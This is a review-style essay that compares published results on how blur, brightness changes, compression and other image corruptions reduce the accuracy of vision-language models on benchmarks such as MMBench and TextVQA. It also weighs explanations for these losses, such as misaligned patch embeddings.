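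The InternVL family lost 0.7 points to mild motion blur, about 3 to medium and 7.3 to strong. Motion blur was not among the five most harmful strong changes for any model on MMBench, which limits how much the other families can have lost to it. For example, Qwen3-VL-30B lost at most 5.7 points and Molmo2-4B at most 7.8.

Zoom blur may have done more harm than motion blur because of the settings. The strong motion blur smears every point by up to 15 pixels. If the largest magnification is 1.10, zoom blur smears any point over 150 pixels from the centre by more than 15 pixels. In a picture 600 pixels wide and 400 high, about 70% of the area is that far out.

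Strong darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, about a seventh as much as strong zoom blur did. This is surprising, because darkening weakens every edge as much as an equal loss of contrast does, and reduced contrast harms ResNet-50 badly. Vision transformers may cope better because their layer normalisation cancels much of a change in scale. The simulated darkening also lacks the sensor noise that real dim light brings.

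An appendix lists a larger loss for the Qwen family, 4.0 points under strong "brightness", but doesn't specify whether this means darkening or brightening. Elsewhere, the paper reports that strong "brightness" turned a correct answer into a wrong one 3.1% of the time, averaged across the three Qwen models. The accuracy drop equals these losses minus any wrong answers that became right, so it can't exceed 3.1 points under the same setting. The 4.0-point loss therefore probably comes from a different setting, most likely brightening. Strong zoom blur still lowered the Qwen family's accuracy by almost three times as much.

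Writing out the reasoning did not protect the models from corrupted pictures. On MMBench, the two reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL lost an average of 1.8 and 3.0 points over all 133 settings, while versions of the same sizes that answered with a single letter lost about 1.9 and 2.5. On MMMU-Pro, reasoning raised accuracy on clean pictures from 31.5% to 43.5% for the 4B model and from 35.2% to 50.0% for the 8B model. But average losses to corruption also rose, from about zero to 2.5 points for the 4B model and from about 0.5 to 3.8 for the 8B model. A model that reasons may make more use of the picture and so lose more accuracy when the picture is corrupted.

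### Do blurred pictures misalign the patches?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that the fragility comes from the way a vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. If a corruption moves or distorts a patch's content, the embedding may no longer match what the model learned in training. Brightness changes and compression leave the content of each patch in place, so the embeddings should stay usable.

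The most harmful changes fit this idea. Elastic distortion bends the contents of patches, and zoom blur drags them outward. Strong JPEG compression, which leaves shapes where they were, did almost no harm. Changes that the researchers class as spatial or resampling caused 65.5% of the drops of more than 10 points on MMBench and all of those on MMMU-Pro.

Upsampling is harder to interpret. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, and a model that resizes its input would mostly undo the enlargement. The paper lists enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, but doesn't describe any cropping. If the program cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, a factor of 6 would leave only 1/36 of the scene, and many answers would be wrong because the relevant object was missing.

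Glass blur only partly fits the hypothesis. It swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, which disturbs the small-scale structure that the hypothesis is about. The mild setting caused an average loss of 8.1 points, five times as much as strong darkening. But the loss was smaller at the strong setting, falling from 7.0 points to 4.1 for the Qwen family and from 9.8 to 7.1 for the InternVL family.

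The settings suggest a possible reason, since they list only the smoothing width as changing between levels. If the pixel swaps were the same at every level, wider smoothing would hide more of the jagged edges the swaps create. The models may then be reacting more to false fine detail than to displaced content, much as classifiers react to added noise. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Some changes that leave every edge in place also did serious harm. Inverting the colours lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points. Solarisation, which inverts only the brighter pixels, lowered scores by 8.5 to 12.9 points at the strong setting, depending on the model family. Strong rotation and shearing move most of the picture into different patches, but neither was among the five most harmful changes at the strong setting for any model on MMBench.

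Cutting pictures into patches cannot be the whole explanation, because glass blur and zoom blur also severely harm ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and ResNet-50 does not use patches.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, cut pictures into a 4-by-4 grid of tiles and shuffled them. This lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NEXT at naming objects by only about 2 points, though InstructBLIP lost 7. The two LLaVA models evidently do not depend much on the overall layout to name an object. But the shuffle doesn't test the patch hypothesis directly, because if an encoder divides a 336-pixel picture into 14-pixel patches, each tile contains 36 whole patches, which the shuffle moves without altering.

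One could also test the hypothesis by moving the embeddings back towards those of the clean picture, which should help if misaligned embeddings cause the errors. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to do this in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*. They connected a new image encoder, DINOv3, to the language models of existing VLMs, and used pictures with noise, blur, compression and altered exposure.

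With LLaVA-1.5, the repair lowered the average score on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 58.99 to 58.82. Retraining the link between the encoder and the language model without changing the embeddings raised it to 59.74. The repair did not bring the embeddings closer to the clean ones when Zhu and colleagues checked it on some of the GQA pictures, so the experiment shows that this repair was ineffective but does not count against the hypothesis.

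No experiment has isolated the cause. A useful test would give the same blurred pictures to two VLMs that differ only in their encoder, one with patches and one without. Another would enlarge the pictures by the average magnification of a zoom blur without smearing them, to separate the effect of displacement from that of lost detail.

### Other tests of blur in vision-language models

Blur is especially harmful when a model has to read text. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLMs with noise, motion blur, defocus, snow and fog. The table shows percent accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. For the fourth column, a separate program deblurred the motion-blurred pictures before the model processed them.

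| Model | Clean | Motion blur | Motion blur, deblurred | Defocus | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 63.8 | 55.1 | 59.4 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.9 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 54.2 | 73.7 |

Motion blur lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the best model at reading text, by 16.5 points, while fog lowered it by only about 4. Deblurring restored between half and two thirds of what each model lost to motion blur, so much of the writing was still recoverable. Deblurring did not help with defocus. These results fit the simplest explanation of why blur does harm, which is that it removes fine detail such as thin pen strokes and printed letters. Xing and colleagues did not test zoom blur or brightness shifts.

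On other tasks, some scores rose slightly. On MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 23.3% to 24.4% under either motion blur or defocus. Xing and colleagues found that the model's attention became more concentrated on parts of the picture as the corruption grew, and suggest that this helped it focus. A simpler explanation is that the model made little use of the pictures even when they were clean. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 61.6% on the clean pictures, lost 5 points under each blur.

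Average accuracy can also hide opposite changes in individual answers. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 VLMs with 19 corruptions at five severities. Overall, 23% of the initially correct answers became wrong, while 10% of the initially wrong ones became correct. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to every option before and after corruption. Their score falls if a model assigns less probability to a correct answer or more to a wrong one, even if its choice stays the same.

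By this score, blur did more damage to originally correct answers than noise, weather, digital damage or changes in brightness and colour. Sui and colleagues think blur does this by removing outlines, small text and other fine detail, but say their results do not prove it. They chose the 849 questions from a pool of 4,000 partly because corruption changed three small models' answers to them. The results therefore show which corruptions do the most damage on questions that are sensitive to corruption, but not how often corruption would make models get ordinary questions wrong.

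Chandhok and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that VLMs are "fairly robust" to many common corruptions. In their test, the models had to pick the central object of a photograph from a short list. Motion blur lowered LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy from 94.1% to 90.5% and LLaVA-1.5's only from 90.2% to 90.0%. Gaussian noise lowered their accuracy by 11.1 and 5.2 points, respectively. The researchers left out brightness because they chose corruptions that affect VLMs more.

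The two findings are compatible, since a person can tell a blurred bus from a blurred cat but can't read the number on the bus. The small losses also understate the damage to the encoder. When Chandhok and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, motion blur lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered the accuracy of the model's written answers by only 0.2. They found that the language model often fails to use information from the encoder, so losing some of it affects the answer less.

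The strength of the blur also matters. In Erol's *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 lowered the accuracy of both a 7-billion-parameter model and a 500-million-parameter model by 3 percentage points, but the program cut the kernel off at 5 by 5 pixels, which reduced the effective σ to about 1.3. The test used 100 pictures that both models had originally answered correctly, so each model got only three wrong after the blur, too few to show whether small models are more sensitive to it.

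### When blur changes what a picture means

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, left out motion and zoom blur because these "may change the meaning of picture". They kept defocus, noise and JPEG compression, and asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus how confident they were in their answers. On easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the pictures got worse, but the models stayed about as confident as before.

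The reason for leaving out the two blurs matters more for VLMs than for classifiers. A motion-blurred car is still a car, so the label "car" stays correct. But motion blur can make a parked car look as if it is moving, and zoom blur can make a still scene look as if the camera is moving quickly toward it. A VLM asked whether the car is moving may reasonably answer "yes" based on the blurred picture, even though the answer key has "no".

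Saxena and colleagues changed only the pictures and kept the original answer keys, so a model would lose the point for an answer that fits the changed picture but not the original. Flipping pictures from left to right shows this more clearly. The nine models lost 6.9 points on MMBench when the pictures were flipped, but flipping a picture changes the correct answer to a question about which of two people stands on the left.
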